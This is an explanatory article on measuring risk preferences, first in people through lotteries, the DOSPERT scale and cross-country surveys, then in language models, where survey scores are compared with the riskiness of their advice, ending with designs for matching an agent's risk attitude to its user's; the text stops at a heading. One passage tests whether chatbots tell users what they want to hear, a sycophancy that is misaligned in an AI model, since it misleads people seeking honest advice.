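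Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured the three dispositions separately in 658 pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18, at four German schools. Each pupil made 18 choices between a sure amount and an equal chance of two payoffs. The first choice was between 70 "taler", the experiment's currency, and a coin flip for 140 or nothing. If the pupil took the sure amount, the next one offered was lower; otherwise it was higher. After every three choices, the researchers knew one certainty equivalent to within about 9 taler. The six certainty equivalents from each pupil were enough to estimate a utility curve without assuming the power formula.

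On average, the pupils were risk-averse, prudent and temperate. The researchers compared these measures with pupils' reports of their own behaviour. Prudence was strongly related to health behaviour, especially compulsive smartphone use, and the relationship also held when they included smoking, drinking and being overweight. Risk aversion was unrelated to health behaviour and financial decisions, but it was related to environmentally friendly behaviour, efforts to prevent bad events and a preference for competitive pay. Temperance was related to investing, prevention and cautious planning. Measuring only risk aversion would have missed the relationship between teenagers' attitudes to risk and their health behaviour.

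These results offer another explanation for why lottery tasks often fail to predict behaviour. The tasks may measure risk aversion reasonably well, but the behaviour may depend more on prudence. Schneider and Sutter tested whether noise could explain their findings and concluded that it could not. Still, the behaviour was self-reported, and the pupils came from only four schools, so the same pattern may not hold for adults choosing a pension.

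The pupils also answered a standard survey question about their willingness to take risks. As in many earlier studies, their answers predicted more of their behaviour than the lottery measure of risk aversion did. Schneider and Sutter found that the answers were as strongly related to prudence and temperance as to risk aversion, although researchers usually interpret them as a measure of risk aversion alone.

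## Self-reported willingness to take risks

The survey question takes a few seconds to answer, and it predicted the German pupils' behaviour better than lotteries did. In one common version, people rate "in general, how willing or unwilling you are to take risks" from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (very willing), and that number is their score. Mata and colleagues note that some economists and psychologists dismiss such answers as "cheap talk", because people face no penalty for answering falsely.

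### One question, thirty items and a staircase

The general question leaves people to decide what counts as a risk. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), which Elke Weber and colleagues introduced in 2002, lists specific activities instead. *Testing Invariance in Risk Taking* (Blais and Weber, 2006) describes the current version, which has six items for each of five domains. Researchers have also given DOSPERT to language models.

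| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical | Having an affair with a married man or woman |
| Financial | Investing 10% of annual income in a new business |
| Health and safety | Having unprotected sex |
| Social | Disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue |
| Recreational | Taking a weekend sky-diving class |

Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score for each domain is the sum of its six ratings, so it can range from 6 to 42. In a sample of 359 Canadians and other North Americans, the average score was 32.6 for social risks and 16.9 for ethical ones.

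In the full version, respondents also rate how risky each activity seems. Two people may both be likely to go sky-diving, one because they enjoy danger and the other because they think it's safe. Weber's theory is that people behave differently across domains mainly because they see different amounts of risk in them, while their attitude to the risk they see is fairly constant. Researchers can estimate that attitude from how much a person's likelihood ratings fall as their risk ratings rise. Most studies use only the likelihood ratings, which don't show whether someone enjoys danger or thinks the activity is safe.

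*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compares 76 countries using the Global Preferences Survey, which combines the general question with five hypothetical choices. In the German version, each choice is between a sure amount and a draw that is equally likely to pay €300 or nothing. The sure amount starts at €160. If the respondent takes it, the next offer is €80, and if they prefer the draw, it is €240. The steps then get smaller, until the five answers place the respondent's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value as much as the draw, within about €10. The answers give a score from 1 (most cautious) to 32.

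Someone with an r of 0.5 values this draw at €75, so they take the €160 and the €80, then turn down €40, €60 and €70, for a score of 8. If they choose the draw by mistake in the first question, every later offer is at least €170, so they accept them all and score 17, slightly above a risk-neutral person's score. A mistake in the second question raises the score only to 9.

The researchers combine the two parts by expressing each in standard deviations from the world average, then giving the staircase a weight of 0.47 and the general question 0.53. They rescale the result to a world average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

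### Thirty-nine measures and a general factor

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared self-reports with lottery tasks in the same 1,507 adults whose results on six tasks disagreed widely. It used 39 measures of three kinds. Propensity measures, such as the general question and DOSPERT, record how willing people say they are to take risks. Frequency measures record how often they do risky things, such as smoking or gambling. Behavioural measures come from tasks such as lotteries and the balloon game.

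Propensity measures correlated with each other at 0.20 on average and behavioural ones at 0.08. Between the two kinds, the average was only 0.06.

The researchers then fitted a bifactor model, in which each measure can reflect one general factor and one or more specific factors, such as health or financial risk. The general factor, which they called R, accounted for 61% of the variance that the model explained, but the model explained only 31% of all the variance, so R accounted for about 19% of the total. R explained a good part of the variance in many propensity and frequency measures but little or none in the behavioural ones. The only specific factor that linked several tasks covered choices between lotteries. Under a stricter rule for including measures, 13 of the 39 remained, and none was behavioural.

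R was also stable over time. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their two sets of R scores correlated at 0.85, compared with an average of 0.68 for single propensity measures and 0.46 for behavioural ones. R's advantage is partly due to combining many measures, which cancels random error, but combining the lottery tasks brought no comparable improvement.

R is therefore a reasonable thing to measure to learn how willing a person is to take risks in general. But R and a person's choices in lotteries predict each other poorly.

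### Separating error from change

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers many more measures, 358 in all, from 579,114 respondents in 57 samples. All the samples came from panels that questioned the same people repeatedly. The researchers used the original answers to calculate 74,264 test-retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years.

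A low correlation after ten years could mean that the measure is noisy or that people changed. To separate these, the researchers fitted a model that predicts how the correlation declines:

correlation after t years = reliability × [1 − change × (1 − stability^t)]

Reliability has its usual meaning. Change is the share of the reliable variance that comes from things that can change, such as income or health. Stability is how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next.

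Suppose a measure of risk-taking has a reliability of 0.6, half of the true variation between people is permanent, and the other half has a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. The expected correlation between test and retest is then 0.6 for an immediate retest, 0.54 after one year, 0.40 after five and eventually 0.30. A measure with a reliability of 0.3 would give 0.30 at every interval if the trait it measured were entirely permanent. After several decades, the two measures would have about the same retest correlation, even though the first is twice as reliable.

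| Type of measure | Reliability | Highest domain | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | Recreation, 0.66 | Work, 0.52 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | Smoking, 0.91 | Ethics, 0.18 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | Investment, 0.33 | Insurance, 0.21 |

Most propensity measures in the data were single questions, while most behavioural ones combined several choices. By the Spearman-Brown formula, people would have to take a typical behavioural task in five separate sittings to match the reliability of one question asked once. Frey and colleagues' laboratory tasks had reliability above 0.25, so careful administration may help.

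A reliability of 0.61 is still low for describing one person, since it leaves a standard error of 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 for a behavioural measure. Self-reports are fairly stable over time, though. Mata and colleagues estimate that the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers is about 0.5 after five years and falls little further by ten. For lotteries, they put the five-year correlation at about 0.2. People's relative positions are most stable in middle age, so a score from a 20-year-old goes out of date sooner than one from a 50-year-old.

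Like other estimates of reliability, these figures include any answering habits that persist from year to year.

### How far the measures agree

Under the attenuation formula, the correlation between a propensity measure and a behavioural measure has a ceiling of √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15. The table gives their average for every pairing, along with the ceiling and the error-corrected correlation, both calculated from the average reliabilities.

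| Pairing | Observed | Ceiling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity with propensity | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Frequency with frequency | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural with behavioural | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Propensity with behavioural | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Propensity with frequency | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Frequency with behavioural | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Measurement noise explains much of the weak correlation between questions and tasks, but not all of it. After correction for noise, the correlation is 0.38, so the two kinds of measure share about 14% of their variance.

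The corrected figure of 0.80 suggests that behavioural measures agree well with each other once noise is removed. This figure deserves caution because dividing by a reliability as low as 0.25 magnifies any error in the reliability estimate. The behavioural measures in these panels also covered only gambling, investment, insurance and work. Frey and colleagues used more varied tasks and found much weaker agreement. People may therefore have a common disposition across similar choices about money that does not extend to tasks involving balloons and cards.

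Bagaïni and colleagues also tested why some pairs of measures agree more than others. Whether two measures concerned the same domain explained 11.2% of the variation in correlations, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%. Reliability explained less than 1%, which the researchers take as evidence that noise is not the main reason for disagreement. This doesn't contradict the ceiling of 0.39, because reliability differs systematically between types of measure, so an analysis that includes type may attribute some of the effect of noise to type.

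Frey and colleagues likewise found that the gap between questions and tasks persisted after they corrected for error. A developer who replaced a client's lottery score with the client's answer to the general question would therefore be measuring something different, rather than the same thing more precisely.

### A shared format or a shared disposition

Self-reports could agree with each other for reasons unrelated to risk. If a quarter of the variance in every rating came from a habit of choosing high numbers, ratings of two unrelated dispositions would correlate at 0.25. People may also think of themselves as daring and answer every question to match that image.

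Propensity and frequency measures correlate only weakly even though both are self-reports, so describing oneself is clearly not enough to produce agreement. But frequency questions usually ask for a count, such as the number of drinks in the past week, and a habit of choosing high ratings would have less effect on a count. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with a bias specific to rating scales, and also with willingness being real but only one cause of behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that people need a car to drive dangerously, and that heavy drinking may reflect addiction more than an appetite for risk.

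Better evidence comes from sources that don't depend on how the respondent uses a scale, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew the respondent. For laboratory tasks, the figure was about 0.1. People who know the respondent may still share the respondent's mistaken self-image.

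Self-reports and reports by others have also predicted teenage pregnancy, drug use and financial security, even after researchers accounted for intelligence and social background. Mata and colleagues conclude that self-reports are informative and that no evidence so far shows that lottery tasks predict better. They also stress that few studies have tested prediction, and some of those measured related traits such as self-control. Bagaïni and colleagues want future studies to use hospital visits, investment portfolios and arrest records as outcomes, so that the same person isn't the source of both the prediction and the result.

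On present evidence, the shared format probably inflates the agreement between self-reports but can't explain all of it. The general question is better for ranking people by their overall willingness to take risks. The evidence doesn't show how an answer of 7 translates into euros, or whether a 7 means the same thing in different countries.

### Seventy-six countries

Falk and colleagues chose their two measures in an experiment where 409 German undergraduates made choices for real money and answered many candidate survey questions. The researchers kept the combination that best predicted the paid choices, and took the weights of 0.47 and 0.53 from the same analysis. This is a stronger basis than intuition, but it judges self-reports by how well they predict lottery choices, even though lottery choices are noisier than self-reports. Picking the best items from a long list in one sample also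 tends to exaggerate how well they will predict choices in other samples.

The researchers then tried the survey on 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries, who explained the questions in their own words. Some Muslim participants objected to the word "lottery", so the researchers changed it to "draw". Translators checked each version by translating it back, and the researchers scaled the sums of money to local incomes.

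The final survey covered 80,000 people in samples designed to represent their countries. The table shows regional averages in standard deviations from the world average.

| Region | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 |
| South America | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 |
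| Eastern Europe | −0.12 |

Nationality is a weak basis for guessing how much risk someone wants. Differences between countries accounted for only 9% of the variation between individuals. Measurement error inflates the variation within countries, but even if the measure's reliability were 0.6, correcting for it would raise that share only to 15%. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from sub-Saharan Africa would score higher than one from Western Europe about 63% of the time.

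People who scored higher were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, and Falk and colleagues report that such relationships were similar in almost all countries. This supports using the measure to compare people within a country, but not to compare national averages.

The staircase can also mismeasure attitudes to risk. A score of 31 or 32 requires choosing the draw over a sure €300, the most the draw can pay. In Vietnam, 118 of 1,000 respondents made the equivalent choice, which no ordinary attitude to risk can explain. Random answers average 16.5, close to a risk-neutral person's score, so confusion can make a cautious population look more willing to take risks. In one of the languages used in Uganda, the survey offered ten times the intended prize without raising the sure amounts. The person with an r of 0.5 would then score the maximum of 32 instead of 8. Only 132 people received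 this version, too few to affect the world results much.

Comparisons with older surveys give the risk scores moderate support. Across countries, the scores correlated at 0.32 with a World Values Survey item on adventure and risk, and at −0.38 with an index of "uncertainty avoidance". *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to 116 countries by combining the two surveys. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of this work, populations whose ancestors separated longer ago differ more in willingness to take risks. How people answer surveys could follow the same pattern, since they also pass those habits on through their culture.

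### Few tests of invariance

Standard tests of invariance need several items, so they can't show whether the single general question works the same way in every country. A higher national average could mean that people there are more willing to take risks, or that they give higher answers at the same level of willingness, and the data can't distinguish the two. DOSPERT has enough items for a proper test, but Shou, Olney and Wang (2022), in *Cross-cultural assessment and comparisons of risk tolerance across domains*, found that very few studies had compared its structure between East Asian and Western samples. The one they cite reported that the five domains fitted East Asian answers poorly.

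Blais and Weber compared 172 English speakers with 187 French speakers in Quebec. For the likelihood ratings, loadings were equal in the two languages, so the scale reached metric invariance, but they did not test intercepts. They also analysed small groups of items instead of individual items, which can hide an item that works differently in translation.

Internal consistency (alpha) was lower in French, and a Chinese sample of 493 adults studied by Shou and colleagues had similar problems.

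| Domain | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Financial | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Health and safety | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Social | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Recreational | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Shou and colleagues suggest that some DOSPERT items have a different meaning in China. An affair counts as an ethical risk in DOSPERT, but in China it may be mainly a social one, because it could shame the whole family. Activities such as white-water rafting are less available there, so a low rating may reflect unfamiliarity more than caution.

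They therefore built a new scale that states the risk in each item and asks people how pleasant the situation would feel. Of its 43 items, 41 had intercepts similar enough in the Chinese sample and a sample of 493 Americans to compare the groups' averages. After adjustment for age and gender, the Chinese respondents were more tolerant of health and recreational risks, and the groups did not differ significantly in the other four domains. Earlier research had found Australians more tolerant than Chinese and South Koreans in similar areas, but the students in that research rated only the activities they found personally relevant. The samples differ too much to compare the results directly, but the new result is easier to interpret because both groups rated the same items and the researchers checked whether the items worked similarly in both.

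Problems can also arise within one country. *Is the DOSPERT gender invariant?* reports that the scale failed even configural invariance between men and women in a bifactor model. Men usually report taking more risks than women, and that difference may partly reflect which activities the scale includes.

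## The risk attitudes of language models measured three ways

People's answers to risk surveys and their choices between lotteries predict each other poorly. A developer who wants to know how much risk a language model will encourage therefore has to find out which measure, if either, predicts the model's behaviour. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested this on 54 models that six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026, and on 547 people in the United States and Britain. They compared both measures with responses to real dilemmas about risk, similar to those chatbot users ask about.

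### Scoring a survey, a lottery and a piece of advice

In the main survey, each model rated from 1 to 7 how likely it would be to do each of the 30 DOSPERT activities if it were in a position to do so, and its score is the average rating. A second survey had 53 questions about risk.

For the lotteries, the researchers found each respondent's certainty equivalent, the sure payment worth as much to them as the gamble. They offered models a chance of winning $10 (25%, 50% or 75%) against sure payments that rose a dollar at a time. The score is

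small-lottery score = (certainty equivalent − expected value) / prize

averaged over the three gambles. Someone who values an even chance of $10 at $4 scores (4 − 5)/10, or −0.1, and any negative score means risk aversion. Five larger gambles had prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion. For these the researchers divided by the expected value instead, so valuing a 1% chance of $10 million at $30,000 gives a score of −0.7.

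Participants wrote 508 dilemmas about their own lives, such as whether to pay to train for a new career when the money might be wasted. The researchers took another 26 from public records of chatbot conversations. They scored the riskiness of the advice a respondent *gives* and of the advice a respondent *prefers*.

Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared pairs of replies to the same dilemma and picked the one with the riskier advice or called a tie. The Bradley-Terry model turned these verdicts into one score per respondent. On the participants' dilemmas, Grok 4.20 scored 0.53 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored −0.56. Leaving ties aside, that gap of 1.09 means Gemini should pick Grok's reply as the riskier one about three times as often as Terra's.

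Respondents compared a reply from Terra, which gives cautious advice, with a reply from Grok, which gives bold advice. They rated their preference from −2 (strongly prefer Terra) to 2 (strongly prefer Grok).

Every person completed DOSPERT and the small lotteries, and had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their lottery choices. In addition, 254 people rated replies to their own two dilemmas, and 293 others wrote replies to four dilemmas each.

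### Why only 29 models counted

Fish and colleagues dropped models whose scores they considered uninterpretable. To be kept, a model had to correctly answer at least 95% of a set of questions on the economics of risk and be consistent on every instrument. For example, the standard deviation of its repeated answers to a survey question could average no more than 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge compared two of the model's own replies to the same dilemma, the result had to be a tie at least 40% of the time.

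These rules removed 25 of the 54 models. All three xAI models and seven of Anthropic's nine remained, but only three of the 15 from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the results apply mainly to American models. The researchers also excluded 293 of the 840 people they recruited, for reasons such as not paying attention or appearing to use AI to write their dilemmas.

More capable models were more consistent. Across 52 models with a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, this relationship was statistically significant for seven of the eight risk measures and weaker for the small lotteries. But a consistent score isn't necessarily a good predictor of behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behaviour in seven models, even though a single ranking of outcomes predicted 94% of each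 model's further choices on average.

### What predicted the advice

The table shows five of the 29 models, with scores for advice based on the participants' dilemmas.

| Respondent | DOSPERT | Advice given | Advice preferred | Small lotteries | Large lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 0.53 | −1.09 | −0.013 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 0.25 | −0.99 | −0.043 | −0.43 |
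| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.54 | −0.56 | −1.43 | −0.017 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | 0.65 | −1.41 | −0.033 | −0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 0.04 | −1.43 | −0.017 | −0.42 |
| Average of 29 models | 2.67 | 0.00 | −1.35 | −0.018 | −0.32 |
| Average person | 3.03 | – | −0.45 | −0.041 | – |

Models that scored higher on the surveys gave riskier advice and were less averse to Grok's risky replies. Neither set of lotteries predicted either outcome. In people, DOSPERT predicted the advice they preferred but not the advice they wrote, and the small lotteries predicted neither.

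DOSPERT survey scores are useful for comparing how risky different models' advice is, but they leave a lot of room for exceptions. In the published scores, the correlation between DOSPERT and the riskiness of advice is 0.39, so the survey accounts for about 15% of the variance in advice between models. GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice of all 29 models despite a below-average survey score. The researchers estimated that a model one point higher on DOSPERT recommends the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often, but the 29 models' scores span only 1.28 points.

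The correlation between DOSPERT scores and preferred advice was 0.53 in models and 0.13 in people. Fish and colleagues describe the survey's predictive power as "amplified" in models. Some of this difference probably comes from better measurement of the models' preferences, since each person rated two pairs of replies, while each model rated 508 pairs three times. If the people's ratings had a reliability of 0.3, for example, correcting for attenuation would raise their correlation to about 0.24. The lack of a relationship in people's written advice is also weak evidence, because four replies to strangers' problems reveal little about the advice a person usually gives.

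### Checks on the judge, the wording and the sample

The judge agreed with participants about which of two replies was riskier in 66% of cases, against 39% expected by chance. A looser standard, which counts a tie as agreeing with any answer, hardly tests the judge, because agreement was 92% against 88% expected by chance. Random mistakes largely cancel over 508 dilemmas, but a tendency to rate blunt language as risky would not. Two other judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.96), so the ranking probably doesn't reflect a bias specific to one judge, though all three could share a bias.

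The researchers therefore tested whether writing style explained the result, and found that it explained little. They reduced each reply to its recommendation, such as "quit your job" or "keep your job", and recalculated the scores. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.89. For preferred advice, they had five models rewrite the bold and cautious replies in their own styles, and all 25 combinations produced nearly the original ranking.

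Changing the prompt also made little difference. But when models reasoned least before answering, their DOSPERT scores no longer clearly predicted the advice they gave. The relationship grew stronger as models reasoned more.

A chatbot may also tell people what they want to hear. Fish and colleagues found no significant effect of the dilemma writer's DOSPERT score on the advice. They estimated the effect at about 3 percentage points per survey point, with a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way, so it could still be as large as the effect of the model's own score.

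The choice of dilemmas mattered more than the researchers' summary suggests. For the 26 dilemmas from chatbot conversations, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.13 between DOSPERT and the riskiness of advice. That set is small, but it is the only one taken from actual use.

Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so these 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated ones would. Subtracting each company's average from its models' scores barely changes the correlation between DOSPERT and advice given, from 0.39 to 0.34, but lowers the correlation between DOSPERT and advice preferred from 0.53 to 0.09. Most of the relationship with preferred advice therefore reflects differences between companies, especially Anthropic's high scores on both measures. DOSPERT could help someone choose between Claude and GPT, but it would be little help in predicting which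 Claude model prefers bolder advice.

The researchers also tested seven models released after they had collected the main data. Two failed the consistency or ability rules. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly fitted the earlier trend. This is encouraging because the trend was fixed in advance, but five models are too few to show how large the errors usually are.

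### Small gambles as arithmetic

The small lotteries failed partly because many models solved them as maths problems. Of the 29 models, 14 scored exactly −0.017, the result of always choosing the option with the higher expected value. The score is slightly below zero, probably because of a tie. A 50% chance of $10 is worth $5 on average, but a model that takes the sure $5 appears to value the gamble at about $4.50.

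Scores on this test had a standard deviation of 0.016 among models and 0.159 among people. Even a perfectly repeatable score might show only that a model can multiply payoffs by their probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) supports this reading. In its tests of 20 models, the reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff and were little affected by how the options were ordered or framed. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematics was a key reason.

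Fish and colleagues found that models' choices didn't differ much until prizes reached about $1,000. An auditor can raise the stakes of lotteries to that level, but no experimenter could pay people the same sums for comparison. Models' scores on the *large* lotteries ranged from −0.05 to −0.51, so arithmetic doesn't explain why those lotteries failed too.

### The two faces of Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 was the fourth most risk-tolerant of the 29 models on DOSPERT but the third most risk-averse on the large lotteries. It rated white-water rafting in spring at 5 out of 7, calling it "thrilling rather than reckless" with a guide. But it recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, because the user would almost certainly end up with nothing and couldn't repeat the gamble. Most other Anthropic models showed the same split, whereas Grok 4.20 was risk-tolerant on both tests and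 Gemini 2.5 Pro was risk-averse on both.

Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude is open to new experiences but careful with money. But they got similar results when they used only DOSPERT's financial items, which is evidence against this explanation. The results may instead differ because the survey asked for the model's own preferences, while the lottery questions came from a user asking for advice. A model could consistently accept risks for itself and avoid them for someone else. Researchers could test this by offering the same large gambles in both forms. They would still have to explain why the lotteries, which ask for advice, didn't predict the advice models gave on the dilemmas.

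An auditor shouldn't average the two scores, because the average would make Opus 5 look moderate when it is bold in one setting and cautious in the other.

### The same gamble in Chinese and English

Fish and colleagues used only English, so their results don't show whether a model has the same attitude to risk in another language. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese prompts in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, but they were testing whether GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, could predict the lottery choices of survey respondents in four cities. They told the models to play each respondent and supplied the person's age, gender, education, income and city.

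The simulation was run in both languages for the 997 respondents in Hong Kong and the 145 in Nanjing. The table gives the average coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for a more cautious one.

| | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
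| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In Chinese, all four simulations were further from the real respondents, although most of the original data had been collected in Chinese. The change was small except for GPT-4o in Nanjing. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's ten-row price list, on which a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.36 corresponds to five safe choices and 0.95 to seven, so the change of language moved the simulated respondents by about two rows.

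Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English miss cultural cues in Chinese. The translation itself could also have changed the answers, and the experiment used only one wording per language, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't reveal the models' own attitudes, since the prompt had them play a role and compare expected values. Still, the result is a reason to repeat an audit in each language a product supports, because a survey that predicts a model's advice in English might not predict it in Chinese, even if the model gives the same survey answers in both.

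### Why a risk survey worked and prejudice tests did not

The success of DOSPERT conflicts with the results for tests of moral foundations, sexism and racism. When Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on those tests with the models' advice, reference letters and housing recommendations, the correlations were weak or negative. Five differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

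Safety training may distort models' answers to blunt statements about women or Black people. Developers have less reason to train a particular answer about skydiving, which Grok 4.20 rated 6 and GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3. This explanation fits the sexism and racism results well, since safety training would lower the test scores without changing the letters. It fits the moral questionnaire less well, because pride in one's country's history is not a particularly sensitive subject.

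**Model generation.** Jung and colleagues mostly tested open models from 2025 or earlier, some of them very small, and most answered without reasoning first. The relationship that Fish and colleagues found also faded at the lowest reasoning level. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Personality Illusion*, which compared 12 models' personality scores with their behaviour in five tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Overall, the links between scores and behaviour matched the direction expected from people about as often as they would by chance. They matched 43 to 50% of the time for smaller Llama and Qwen models, but 82% of the time for the largest Qwen.

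Jung and colleagues did not exclude inconsistent models, which adds noise and weakens correlations. But noise doesn't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, so it can't fully explain the prejudice results. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed Fish and colleagues' exclusion rules, yet it was one of the clearest cases of a model that scored low on sexism but wrote stereotyped letters.

If the true correlation were 0.39, a study of 16 unrelated models would get a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time and a negative correlation about 7% of the time. The weak results for the moral foundations are therefore compatible with a relationship as strong as the one for risk. Fish and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 for risk is also imprecise. With 29 unrelated models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.66, and the actual interval is wider because models from the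 same company resemble each other.

**Choice of outcome.** DOSPERT and the dilemmas both concern risk in everyday life, and the judge compared the replies on risk. Counting gendered words in a letter is a much less direct measure of sexism. But the moral questionnaire was also compared with advice on everyday dilemmas, so using advice as the outcome doesn't guarantee agreement with a questionnaire.

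Other research suggests that advice is easier to predict than action. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues had five models rank organisations and other entities by preference. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice on where a user should donate. When a donation depended on the model's performance, preferences had small and inconsistent effects on a reading test and no detectable effect on longer agent tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persisted in an agent task depended on who would receive the donation. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers also mispredicted game outcomes, most consistently the model's own payoff.

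### An experiment that could decide

The existing studies can't separate these explanations because they differ in all five respects. A better design would give the same models both sets of tests and both sets of tasks. Researchers could run Jung and colleagues' tests on all 54 of the newer models and analyse the results with and without the 25 that Fish and colleagues excluded. If the sexism test predicted the letters in the newer models but not in the older ones, model generation would be the most likely cause. If the test predicted the letters only after those 25 models were excluded, the most likely cause would be consistency.

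If the test still failed, the cause would probably be the items or the outcome. To find out which, researchers could write a blunt and an innocuous version of each test. A blunt risk item might ask whether people should gamble their savings, while an innocuous sexism item might ask which of two equally qualified colleagues should lead a project. Researchers would then test how well each version predicts two outcomes, advice and actions in an agent task. For both outcomes, judges would compare pairs of responses on one disposition at a time. If the sensitivity of the items is the cause, the innocuous versions should predict both outcomes better than the blunt ones. If the outcome is the cause, both versions should predict advice but not actions.

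Such a study would need about 49 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.39. Enough models exist, but many share a developer or training data, or were built from the same earlier model. Researchers would have to sample across companies and compare models within each company. The comparisons within companies would also show whether a survey can distinguish one version of a model from the next.

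## Matching an AI agent's risk attitude to its user's

An AI agent that books flights or invests money takes risks on someone else's behalf, so its developer has to decide how cautious it should be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner out. Both value a popular new restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, and both know that the new one takes no reservations and has a table only half the time. Nate goes to the new restaurant anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't serve both of them well.

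Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the report with funding from OpenAI.

### A copy of the user or a choice from a menu

The report compares two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude to risk as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool comes in a few versions, each with a risk attitude set by the developer, and the user picks one, much as an employee picks a pension fund. Compromises between the two include a proxy that refuses to copy reckless attitudes and a default risk attitude that is adjusted only part of the way towards the user's.

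Which design is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser makes a wild bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. The adviser has still harmed the client if the client minds exposure to risk itself, but not if the client's caution is only a strategy for getting money. The first view favours a proxy, while the second leaves the developer free to use a better strategy than the user's own.

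How closely an agent should match its user's risk attitude also depends on its role. An assistant that sends emails in the user's name would misrepresent a timid user by acting boldly. A doctor, by contrast, doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient wants.

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the menu because it lets developers leave out reckless options. Similarly, a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the limit. They also doubt that data about users is good enough for close copying.

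### From a user's answers to an agent's actions

To copy a user's risk attitude, the developer elicits the user's choices or judgements about risk, fits a model of the attitude behind them, and uses that model to design actions the user would approve of. The kind of data collected limits which learning methods the developer can use. The examples in the table are for an agent that books travel.

| Data about the user | Learning method | Example |
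|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Imitation | How early the user arrived for past flights |
| Self-report | Prompting | An instruction to avoid tight connections |
| Lottery preferences | Preference modelling | Choices between journeys with uncertain delays |

In one of the report's lottery questions, a journey with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16. The alternative has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who prefers the first is probably avoiding uncertainty. Preference modelling fits a scoring formula to many such choices, as in the kidney studies, and the agent picks the option with the highest score.

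*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) follows a similar plan, in which the developer surveys the user or company to set a target utility function, then steers the model towards it by prompting or training. Training can get close to such a target. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model trained towards a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0045 in a portfolio task ended up at 0.0046. Trained risk aversion may not carry over to other tasks, and even within one task, choosing the right target is harder than reaching it.

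### Why lottery choices invite overfitting

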